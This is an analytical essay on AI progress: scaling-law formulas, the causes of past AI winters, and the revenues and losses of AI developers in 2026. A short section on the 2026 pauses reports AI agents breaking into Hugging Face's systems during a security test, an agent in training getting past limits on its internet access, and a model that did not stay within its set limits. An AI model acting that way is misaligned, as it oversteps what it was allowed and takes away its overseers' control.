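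Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found a mistake in the advice that developers had drawn from the work of Kaplan's group. That group recommended using ten times the computing power to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects that advice with the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights but only 300 billion tokens of training text. Training programs normally make smaller changes to the weights as a run goes on. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for these changes in short and long runs, which distorted the comparison.

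After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that weights and text should grow at the same rate. They fitted this formula:

**L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28**

The first term is a floor that no model can get below. The second falls as the model grows, and the third falls as the model is trained on more text. Chinchilla was trained to test the advice, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better on a wide range of tasks than Gopher, which had four times as many weights and used about the same training computation.

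Even this formula needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from a published chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding had made the published numbers worse. Their version is:

**L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658**

The refit implies about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original formula implied about 70. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published model sizes were ambiguous by as much as 15%, but that the ratio of 20 still held.

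### What ten times the computing buys

For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or 1.974. Ten times the computing allows about 3.2 times as many weights and 3.2 times as much text, which lowers the loss to 1.817 + 0.055 + 0.049, or 1.921. The total falls by only 2.7% because most of it is the floor of 1.817, which training cannot remove. The part that training can remove falls by about a third, from 0.157 to 0.104. Each further tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left, so the loss falls by 0.053, then 0.035, then 0.023.

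The table compares this with the gains in other fields, including three more that Thompson and colleagues studied.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing |
|---|---|
| Depth of chess search | 0.65 ply, or up to 1.3 with pruning |
| Chess rating | 242 Elo points |
| Go rating | 246 Elo points |
| Three-day weather forecasts | A third of a degree |
| Predicting the shape of proteins | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale |
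| Language models, 2020 formula | Loss 11% lower |
| Language models, corrected 2022 formula, from Chinchilla | Loss 2.7% lower; removable part 34% lower |

All of these show diminishing returns, since each further gain takes ten times as much computing as the last. Chess programs improved about as smoothly as language models have, so smooth improvement alone does not show that deep learning is a new regime.

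The curves also lack a theory that explains when they should hold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different experiments can produce different slopes. For example, before the correction of 2022, a formula that had fitted very well led developers to build models that were too large for their training text.

### Whether the gains carry over

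The best evidence that language models differ from chess programs is that their gains extend to many kinds of text and many subjects. Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on web pages and tested them on books and Wikipedia as well as web pages. The loss was somewhat higher on the unfamiliar text, but it fell in step with the loss on web pages as the models grew. Chinchilla also outperformed Gopher on many tests, including an exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects.

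A single training run improves a language model's performance in law, programming and translation, because the training data includes text about all of them. Computing power has always helped in many fields, as the table shows, but weather forecasting and chess each needed their own program and experts, and progress in one did nothing for the other. XCON's rules were of little use even to its sister program XSEL.

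The test of returns to inputs requires that more inputs bring predictable gains, and that these gains extend beyond the demonstration problem. Chess search showed predictable gains by the 1980s, but they never extended beyond chess. Deep learning had met both requirements by 2022, when Chinchilla confirmed a prediction made from smaller models, and it still meets them in 2026. A forecaster who waited for this evidence would have restarted the count about ten years after AlexNet.

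### Limits in 2025 and 2026

The formulas predict loss, but users care about what a model can do. Chinchilla's loss of 1.974 means giving the right token a typical probability of 13.9%. Ten times the computing raises that to 14.6%, and a perfect model would reach only 16.2%. No formula converts such a change into the chance that a model can repair a program or run a project. Kaplan and colleagues themselves warned that smooth progress in loss could hide sudden changes in ability.

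Small changes in loss can matter a great deal. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss was only 1.3% lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on the exam. The two models also differed in a few minor ways. One likely reason for the gap is that most words in a text are routine and only a few determine whether an argument is right, so a model that gets better at predicting those few hardly lowers its average loss. The relationship between loss and exam scores could weaken, though, and the loss alone would not show this.

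Data may run short before computing power does. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated in 2022 that a model with 10 trillion weights should train on 292 trillion tokens. That would take nearly 900 times as much computation as training GPT-4. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens, with wide uncertainty. Developers can reuse text or have models write more, but the 2022 results hold only for training that goes through the text no more than once. Companies also have a reason to use more text per weight than the formula recommends, because a smaller model costs less to run for millions of users.

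Since late 2024, developers have relied more on reasoning models, which use extra computation on each answer. This brings back a form of combinatorial explosion. Suppose a task has d steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. An attempt succeeds with probability p^d, so the model needs about (1/p)^d attempts to succeed once. If p is 90%, a 20-step task takes about eight attempts and a 100-step task about 38,000. If p is 99%, the 100-step task takes about three.

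Better training therefore helps far more on long tasks than repeated attempts do. The calculation is too pessimistic for real models, which can correct some of their mistakes. But it also assumes there is a way to tell which attempt succeeded, which there often isn't for open-ended work. A company also pays for training once and can spread that cost over every user, whereas it pays for reasoning with every answer.

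Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, has similar limits. In ordinary training, a model gets a correction for every token it predicts. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens to solve a problem and learn only whether the final answer was right. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answer. That fits METR's finding that models do worse on work that needs judgement.

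Even so, these newer methods seem to account for much of the recent progress, since models without reasoning have improved less than half as fast on Epoch AI's index. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe only the initial training, so they give less reason to expect the present pace to continue than they would if larger models alone had produced that pace.

Researchers disagree about whether the gains will continue. Todd's case for a significant chance of AGI by 2030 assumes they will. Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, said in November 2025 that an age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research. Thompson and colleagues had warned in 2022 that progress would become very expensive if chips stopped getting cheaper, since ten times the computing would then cost ten times as much.

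Part of this disagreement is about what "slowing" means. Each extra operation has always reduced loss by less than the one before, so diminishing returns are not a new problem. Progress would really be slowing if models had higher loss than the formulas predict, or if lower loss no longer led to better results. Outsiders can rarely check for either, because the leading American companies seldom publish the size, training data or loss of their best models.

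## Why the winters came: technical limits or funding cuts

Research can slow down because a method stops improving or because sponsors cut its funding. If a method stalls despite ample funding, forecasters have evidence that AGI is hard to reach that way, whereas a budget cut may show only that a government had other priorities.

### What each explanation predicts

If technical limits caused the winters, progress should have stalled while money was still coming in, extra money should not have restarted it, and recovery should have waited for a new method or much better inputs. If funding cuts caused them, work that was advancing should have stopped after a cut made for reasons unrelated to its progress. Similar work with another sponsor should have continued, and the old projects should have resumed when the money returned.

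The order of events does not always show whether technical limits or funding cuts caused a winter, because sponsors sometimes cut a programme when they expect it to stall. Cuts can also take years to have an effect. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarises the computer scientist James Hendler's argument that American cuts in the 1970s helped cause the winter of the 1980s. Hendler thinks the delay was five to ten years because projects that were already approved ran to completion. That is possible, but a delay that long would let almost any cut explain almost any winter. DARPA had also returned to funding AI on a large scale in 1983, before the winter began.

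### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In 1964 three American agencies that funded machine translation, including the CIA, sponsored the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review the field. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, had publicly doubted the claims made for AI three years earlier.

ALPAC's 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, found no shortage of human translators. In one test it described, readers of unedited machine translations worked 21% more slowly than readers of human translations and understood 29% less. After eight years, a project at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its output, and translating this way took slightly longer and cost more than translating by hand. The committee recommended more research on language and better tools for translators, but most American funding for machine translation ended.

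The timing fits the technical explanation well, because progress had stalled during a decade of generous spending, before the cut. The recovery fits too. *Between the Booms* reports that in the late 1980s IBM got impressive translations from statistical models trained on large amounts of text, not from the hand-written grammars the government had stopped funding.

A defender of the grammars could reply that nobody knows what they would have achieved with another 20 years of funding. Work continued outside the United States, and in the 1970s a Canadian system began translating weather forecasts. But forecasts use few words and sentence patterns, so the system's success is weak evidence that the approach would have worked on ordinary text.

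### The Mansfield Amendment and DARPA's speech programme

In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, then called ARPA, supported a few well-connected AI laboratories without competitive review or specific promises of results. Congress made this harder in late 1969, when a clause in a military spending law, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, barred the Pentagon from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship" to a military function. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* dates the restriction to 1973 and connects it with fears, during the Vietnam War, that the military had too much power over university research. On either date, Congress was not reacting to the state of AI.

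Congress softened the wording after a year, but DARPA kept asking for clearer military uses. It still funded AI, and in 1971 it began a five-year programme on understanding speech, at about $3 million a year. The targets included a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an error rate below 10%. In 1976 Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, met most of them. It handled 1,011 words with an error rate of about 5%, though it was slow and accepted only sentences that fitted a narrow grammar. DARPA let the programme end without the second phase that researchers had hoped for.

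The speech programme is the best case for the funding explanation, because the work was advancing when the money stopped. IBM's speech research had a different sponsor and kept going. By 1984 IBM had a system that could reliably transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, although a mainframe needed all night to process each sentence.

The prediction that the old work would resume holds up less well. DARPA funded speech research again in the 1980s, and the research progressed well. But the field was moving to IBM's approach, in which systems learned from examples instead of relying on linguists' rules. IBM's largest source of examples was 100 million words of legal documents that it had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust cases. The cut probably set back DARPA's own laboratories more than speech recognition as a whole. IBM did not call its work AI, so a history based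 on AI budgets would miss it.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. It asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divided the field into three categories:

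- **A, advanced automation:** machines that replace people in particular tasks, such as reading printed text or working out the structure of chemicals.
- **C, computer-based studies of the nervous system:** models that help explain how brains and minds work.
- **B, the bridge between them:** mainly building robots, a term that for him included programs that played games or moved imaginary blocks.

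Lighthill thought A and C had clear aims and some respectable results, though fewer than researchers had hoped. He considered B a failure, and since B joined the other two, he doubted that AI was a single field.

His main technical criticism was that researchers had failed to recognise the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of knowledge grows, he argued, the number of ways to group the items grows much faster. Ten facts make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, while 1,000 facts make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Programs worked only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the problem, so much of the intelligence was the programmer's. In chess, for example, the machine provided speed and reliability, but people had worked out how to judge a position.

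Some of these judgements proved more accurate than others. Lighthill reported that people studying the subject thought highly general systems that learned from a large store of knowledge were unrealistic before the end of the century. That was a better forecast than Simon's or Minsky's. He also wrote that money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted" and that learning to recognise words seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. Four years later, the Harpy speech recognition system had a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Lighthill also thought reading handwriting was completely out of reach, but by 1996 banks were using neural networks to read cheques.

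In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy objected that the three categories left out the main purpose of AI, which was to study how problems can be solved, whether by people or machines. Robots and chess programs were experiments for that purpose, so it was unfair to judge them only by what they contributed to industry or brain science. He also pointed out that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it.

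Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system for aircraft as proof that conventional engineering could beat AI. McCarthy answered that the system relied on radio signals and a clear runway, and that landing on an unmarked dirt strip with cows and potholes would require AI.

This is a good defence of AI as a science, but McCarthy conceded much of the criticism of its results. He called progress "only moderately successful" and complained that researchers often announced that a program had done something new without explaining how it worked. He also acknowledged that the inventors of GPS and other supposedly general methods had published predictions that failed because the methods were less general than they thought. He himself lost a £250 bet that a computer would beat a strong human player by 1978.

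In 1973 the council published the survey, with comments by four other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). One of the four was Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory had the most to lose. That May, he and McCarthy argued against Lighthill in a televised debate. Michie's group also had a working robot, Freddy, to counter the claim that robots were failing. By 1973 Freddy could use a camera and a mechanical hand to find the parts of a toy car in a heap and assemble them.

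The council withdrew its support for this work, and Michie's group broke up. AI research in Britain continued on a smaller scale at a few universities. Edinburgh still awarded Geoffrey Hinton a doctorate in AI in 1978, and its researchers helped develop Prolog, the programming language that Japan's Fifth Generation project later used as its starting point.

Lighthill's survey was less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council steered him towards its preferred conclusion from the start, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes the steer as quite strong. Haigh goes further, saying the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, which would have made him judge category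 B harshly whatever its results.

The report is poor evidence that technical failure caused the British cut, because the council seems to have had doubts about Edinburgh already. It is still useful evidence about the state of the field, since McCarthy, who had good reason to dispute it, agreed that many of the hoped-for results had not arrived. Freddy was still improving when its funding ended, but nobody had shown that this was progress towards a general robot.

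### Did the first winter happen?

Haigh argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s, because interest in AI kept rising. Membership of SIGART, the AI group of the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 when the Lighthill report appeared in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. It grew by about 23% a year over that period, compared with 19% a year in the four years before the report. The whole society grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, by which time one in 11 of its members belonged to SIGART.

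Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in print during the 1970s. Its growth had paused in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, dates a boom from 1975, one year into the supposed winter.

Joining a society costs much less than running a robotics laboratory, so these figures cannot show that funding held up. Haigh accepts that DARPA's cuts may have hurt the best-known laboratories. People from those laboratories gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs, which could explain why a problem at a few places came to be remembered as a winter for the whole field. The field also had little commercial activity to lose. On this evidence, the 1970s had several funding cuts but no general winter.

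Growing membership does not show that the methods were improving. Researchers spent much of the 1970s looking for better ways to represent knowledge because general reasoning had disappointed them. Technical progress may therefore have stalled that decade without a winter, which neither explanation predicts.

### The collapse of the late 1980s

The second winter is much clearer, and the order of events favours technical limits.

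| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Researchers warn of a coming collapse; Polit identifies maintenance as probably the largest cost of expert systems |
| 1986 | Attendance at AI conferences peaks |
| 1987 | The market for Lisp machines collapses; DARPA drops its autonomous vehicle at the end of the year |
| 1989 | DEC has 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems |
| 1992 | Japan's Fifth Generation reaches the end of its main programme, fully funded but short of its wider aims |
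| About 1999 | Conference attendance reaches its lowest point |

The problems with maintenance and missing knowledge were visible in 1984, when companies and governments were increasing their spending. DARPA's vehicle and Japan's parallel machines then fell short despite large budgets. Government cuts under Reagan made things worse for American researchers, but they cannot explain why companies that had bought expert systems with their own money stopped using them.

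*How the AI Boom Went Bust* notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. This is some evidence against attributing the winters to technical limits, which should have affected South Korea too. However, South Korea was probably building up a research community from a low base, and more papers do not mean that expert systems had become less brittle there.

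The records of AI also make the winter look deeper than it was. Companies renamed rule-based programs "business logic" and kept using them. In 1988, Judea Pearl published his main book on Bayesian networks, which use probability to update beliefs as evidence comes in. The Turing Award committee recognised that work only in 2011, after 16 years without a prize for AI. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary computers could take dictation. Progress continued with other methods, often under other names, so the winter was mainly a collapse of expert systems and of the label "AI".

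### Why relational databases survived

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. One table might list a shop's customers and another its orders, with a customer number in both. The software can answer questions that nobody planned for when setting up the tables, such as which customers in Leeds have unpaid orders.

Databases and expert systems had similar beginnings. Each started with a bold idea that many people considered impractical, and companies and universities built impressive prototypes. Both led to Turing Awards and to start-ups with close ties to universities. But database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world, while the market for expert-system software collapsed.

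Comparing expert systems with databases helps because both industries sold to large companies at about the same time, so hype, inexperienced start-ups and a poor economy would have affected both. Haigh's explanation is that most companies could not build the skills needed to use expert systems well. Databases need specialists too, but a clerk can add an order without changing how the software handles other orders, whereas adding a rule to an expert system could change how it handled the other rules.

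Comparing only two industries cannot rule out other causes. Databases also had a ready market, because every large company already kept records of customers and orders. Still, the comparison makes it hard to blame the collapse on the business climate alone. The collapse is better evidence of the cost of encoding knowledge by hand than of the difficulty of AGI.

### Two papers on the causes of winters

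Two papers from 2026 put the rival explanations into mathematical form. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar list three kinds of limit on a method:

- **Representation:** it cannot express the answer, as a single-layer perceptron cannot express XOR.
- **Computation:** finding the answer takes too long in the worst case.
- **Statistics:** no realistic amount of data can guarantee that its results will hold up on new cases.

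The paper defines a method as being in a "winter regime" when at least two of these limits apply at once, given the data and computing available. It describes this condition as necessary but not sufficient for a method to collapse. The paper contains no new theorems or archival research, so it shows that the limits existed, but not that sponsors withdrew money because of them.

The condition also does not reliably distinguish failures from successes. By its proponents' own calculation, AlexNet had far fewer labelled images than statistical theory required, and training neural networks is hard in the worst case. Two of the three limits therefore seem to have applied in 2012, just as the present boom began. Proponents could answer that neither limit mattered in practice, but in 2012 the main evidence for that was AlexNet's success. A condition that can be applied only after the result is known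 doesn't help forecast a winter. The limits also can't explain the timing of the winters, because the number of possibilities to search grew just as explosively in 1956 as in 1973.

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, model booms and busts as a process of investment and diffusion. For each technology they follow supply x, demand y, investment z and the size of the market u. The rates of change are:

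- **supply: bz − dx**
- **demand: ry(1 − y/u) − αxy**
- **investment: αxy − cz**

Investment raises supply, and supply uses up demand, which then recovers towards the size of the market. Sales, αxy, attract more investment. The rate α sets how strongly investors respond to sales, and b, c, d and r are other fixed rates. If α is small, the market settles down. With the paper's values, it starts to swing between boom and bust once α exceeds about 0.005, because investors keep adding supply after demand has fallen.

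The full model links ten technologies, and a parameter, σ, sets how strongly demand for one enlarges the markets for its neighbours. Raising σ from 0.001 to 0.005 turns a stable system into one with irregular booms and busts, after which demand eventually falls to zero. The paper recommends spreading knowledge more widely to make AI's growth steadier, but in this version of the model faster diffusion is one cause of the instability.

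Roman and Bertolotti's model shows that a bust can happen without a technical failure, but not that one did, because it has no variable for whether the technology works. They chose the numbers to illustrate possible patterns, not to match a real industry. They compare the busts with data on 6.1 million sales of NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, but discuss the AI winter of the 1980s only in words. A permanent fall to zero also fits AI badly, because AI recovered.

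### What a winter says about AGI

In Davidson's framework, the cause of a winter makes little difference to a forecast based on the count of failures. Suppose a forecaster decides that, because of budget cuts, the years 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993 should not count as attempts. Dropping all 14 raises the chance of AGI in the 20 years after 2026, assuming it has not arrived by then, from 5.1% to 5.3% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and from 14.4% to 16.0% with 1/50. Counting researchers' work instead of years makes part of this correction automatically, because a year in which fewer people do research counts for less.

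The cause of the winters matters more when a forecaster uses them to judge a new method. The end of DARPA's speech program is very weak evidence of how hard AGI is, because the program was meeting its targets. Machine translation before 1966 and expert systems in the 1980s are more worrying precedents. In both cases, people spent heavily on a method that had done well on easy problems, and it then failed to improve enough on harder ones. The comparable warning sign for deep learning would be progress stalling while money is plentiful.

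A funding cut can delay AGI even if it is unrelated to results. Today such a cut would more likely come from investors than from governments. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh contrasts the mostly academic, government-funded AI of the last century with today's commercial, investor-funded AI.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 AI companies slowed some of their own work for reasons other than technical limits or funding cuts. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, working on a security test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

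OpenAI paused more work in September after an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that the new pause covered training, testing and other use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it.

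These pauses differ from the earlier winters because companies were still attracting heavy investment and were worried by what their models had done. The break-in at Hugging Face was real, and independent investigators examined it, though when outsiders never tested a model, it is hard to rule out that safety was an excuse for disappointing performance.

However, a model's failure to stay within its instructions is another kind of technical limit. It makes the model less useful as well as more dangerous, and companies may have to solve this problem before they can let more capable systems work unsupervised.

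The stoppages do not seem to have delayed development for long. Hong has since tested a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and METR's November update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. A pause of a few weeks hardly matters when a forecaster counts failed attempts to build AGI in years. But if companies or governments stopped the most advanced training for several years, the forecaster should not count those years as failed attempts.

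## Revenue and self-financing as a test

A sponsor can end only the research that depends on its money. DARPA could let its speech programme lapse in 1976 because the programme ran on DARPA's funding. No agency could have ended Oracle's work that way, because customers paid for its databases. Knowing how much of the present AI effort customers pay for therefore helps a forecaster judge how long it will last.

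### Three grades of paying use

The test of paying use asks whether customers finance a growing share of the work. A technology can meet it to different degrees:

- **Paying customers:** people outside the project pay something for the results.
- **Covered costs:** sales cover the cost of running the existing business, such as answering users' requests, support and marketing.
- **Self-financing:** earnings also pay for growth, including research and new computers.

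Suppose a company sells $100 million of AI services a year. It spends $70 million on providing and marketing them and $90 million on developing a better model. Its revenue covers its running costs and $30 million of the development, and investors supply the other $60 million. If the investors leave, the company can stay in business, but it has to cut development spending by two-thirds.

Running costs are hard to separate from spending on growth in AI. A developer that stops improving its models soon loses customers to its rivals, so some research is closer to maintenance than to growth. Expert systems had the same problem, since DEC had to keep rewriting XCON's rules for it to stay useful.

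### AI sales in the 1980s

Figures for the 1980s are rough and measure different things. According to the textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, but that total includes robots and vision systems as well as expert systems. Senator's figure of about $1 billion for 1985 is for investment.

Sales in 1985 have to be estimated. If "a few million" means $5 million and "billions" means $2 billion, sales slightly more than doubled each year, reaching about $210 million in 1985 and $450 million in 1986. An often-repeated figure for American sales of AI hardware and software in 1986 is $425 million, so the estimate is probably about right.

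Vendors mainly sold special computers, software tools for building expert systems, and the services of knowledge engineers. Much of the investment never reached a vendor, because IBM, General Electric, General Motors and others built systems for their own use. A large part of the $1 billion therefore probably went on the salaries of their AI groups. DEC was paying for XCON out of the money the system saved, which was a kind of self-financing, but only for one task in one company.

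### Lisp machines

Most AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language in which a variable can hold a number, a word or a list, and its type isn't known until the program runs. To add two variables, an ordinary processor had to check that both held numbers, choose the right kind of addition, and then add. A Lisp machine stored a few extra bits with each item to mark its type, and its circuits checked those bits while adding. Lisp machines also came with unusually good tools for writing and correcting large programs.

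Two companies that grew out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machine Incorporated, sold Lisp machines, as did Texas Instruments and Xerox. Symbolics' first model cost about $70,000. The company's sales peaked at more than $100 million a year in the mid-1980s, so it may have taken about a quarter of the industry's sales. The market for Lisp machines was still small, with perhaps 7,000 sold by 1988.

Sun and Apollo, which made general-purpose workstations, had far more customers. Sun's sales reached $1 billion in 1988, about ten times Symbolics' peak. If Sun and Symbolics had each spent a tenth of their sales on designing the next model, Sun would have spent about $100 million and Symbolics $10 million. Special circuits could not make up for that difference for long, and good versions of Lisp soon became available for ordinary workstations. Lisp Machine Incorporated went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics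 in 1993.

Symbolics had paying customers and was profitable for a few years. But Senator says that research laboratories bought most of the specialised hardware, and many of them depended on public money. When a laboratory spends a grant on a computer, the manufacturer records the money as a sale. An observer in 1985 who looked only at Symbolics' revenue would have overestimated how much of the boom could survive a cut in research budgets.

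### Why the tool vendors failed

Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference Corporation and Carnegie Group sold consulting and "shells", which were inference engines without any rules. As Senator explains, companies wanted finished systems for their line of business, but a shell's buyer still had to collect the knowledge, which was most of the cost. If a shell cost $50,000 and filling it with rules cost $500,000, a free shell would have saved the buyer only 9%.

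Consulting brought in money, but it was hard to expand. Every new customer needed knowledge engineers to interview its specialists, so a vendor had to roughly double its staff to double its sales. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* notes that a shortage of AI specialists was also driving up wages. Cheaper software for personal computers then put downward pressure on the price of tools.

All four companies outlived the boom by at least a decade. A British firm bought Carnegie Group in 1998, Inference was sold in 1999, Teknowledge ceased operating between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019. They had enough customers to survive but never earned the money to fund a new generation of AI.

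Haigh calls the boom of the 1980s a "government-funded AI bubble". That fits the Lisp machines and the Strategic Computing Initiative better than DEC or DuPont, which spent their own money. But corporate demand was often experimental. Peter Hart, who ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger before co-founding an expert-systems firm, recalled new companies appearing at what seemed like one a week. Gill's finding that companies had stopped using most early commercial systems within five years suggests that many were only trying out the technology.

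### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The two largest AI developers now have revenues of tens of billions of dollars a year, though the quality of the figures varies. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it had to publish a prospectus, and American rules require the yearly accounts in a prospectus to be audited. OpenAI has not published one, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026). OpenAI's figures for 2026 come from press reports about what it told investors.

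The operating loss equals the costs of running and developing the business minus revenue. The fourth column shows revenue divided by those costs.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of costs covered | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | 11% | Prospectus, full year |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% | Prospectus, full year |
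| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | 96% | Prospectus, part year |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | 97% | Prospectus, unaudited |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion | 38% | Audited, leaked |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $13.5 billion | 43% | Press reports |

Anthropic's figures up to June come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The third-quarter figures for both companies come from two reports by Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* and the later *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. The companies count revenue differently. If a customer buys $10 of Anthropic's service through a cloud company that keeps $2, Anthropic records $10 of revenue and $2 of costs, whereas OpenAI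 records only its own share of some such sales. This makes Anthropic's revenue look somewhat larger than it would under OpenAI's method.

Headlines also reported a net loss of $104 billion for Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* attributes $94 billion of the loss to an accounting adjustment. Investors held notes that could convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company, so this part of the loss is not evidence of whether revenue from customers covers the company's costs.

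Both companies clearly have paying customers. Anthropic also covers its running costs. Its third-quarter loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge connected with matching charitable donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

OpenAI is a closer case. In 2025 it spent $34 billion, including $19.2 billion on research and development and $5.7 billion on sales and marketing. Its revenue covered the remaining $9.1 billion of costs, but not the $14.8 billion total once sales and marketing are added. If some of the research is maintenance, the shortfall is larger.

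### Who pays for growth?

Anthropic's record on self-financing is surprisingly good up to the middle of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the first half of the year the company took in $3.93 billion more from its operations than it spent on them, and invested only $482 million in equipment. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the company had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion.

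The investment in equipment is small partly because other companies built most of the data centres. Tully explains that when Anthropic rents capacity from a company such as Microsoft, the landlord buys the chips and other gear, which make up about 80% of a data centre's cost. Anthropic pays over several years. Its customers may eventually cover the whole cost, but for now the landlords have to provide the money.

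Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all on computing, with $70 billion due within 12 months. At the end of October its revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). If revenue stayed at that level, only $11 billion would be left after those payments for a year of staff, marketing and everything else, which cost nearly $6 billion in the third quarter alone. But the annual rate had risen by $10 billion during October.

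The cost of computing adds further uncertainty. Tully reports that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The figure for the third quarter is about $1.70, calculated from the nine-month costs in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Demand had exceeded the capacity Anthropic had reserved, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Jay Goldberg, an analyst quoted in the same report, thinks the company's profits may be temporary.

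OpenAI is far from self-financing. Dina's December report, which relies on *The Information* and the *Financial Times*, gives these forecasts:

| Year | Forecast revenue | Forecast cash burn |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $35 billion | $45 billion |
| 2027 | $105 billion | $40 billion |

Cash burn is the amount by which a company's spending, including on equipment, exceeds the cash it takes in. The 2026 cash burn figure is about 80% above OpenAI's earlier forecast. In July the company had told investors to expect a total shortfall of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. So even if revenue triples next year, investors and lenders will still be paying for much of the growth.

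There is reason to treat that revenue forecast cautiously. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. By December it was still trying to complete a $20 billion funding round and had given investors more time.

In 2026, deep learning meets the original test's criterion of paying use, because customers pay a growing share of both companies' costs. Only Anthropic has come close to self-financing, and it has been close for less than a year.

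### Advertising and cloud income

The largest technology companies can pay for data centres with money from their other businesses. After their first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about $725 billion, up from $410 billion in 2025. Advertising pays for most of this spending at Alphabet and Meta, and cloud services pay for much of it at Amazon and Microsoft.

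Such spending does not count as self-financing, however profitable the companies are. Schlumberger's AI laboratory also depended on a profitable business, and was easy to close when it disappointed. But current spending produces computing capacity that companies can rent to others, whereas a failed expert system was worth almost nothing to anyone else.

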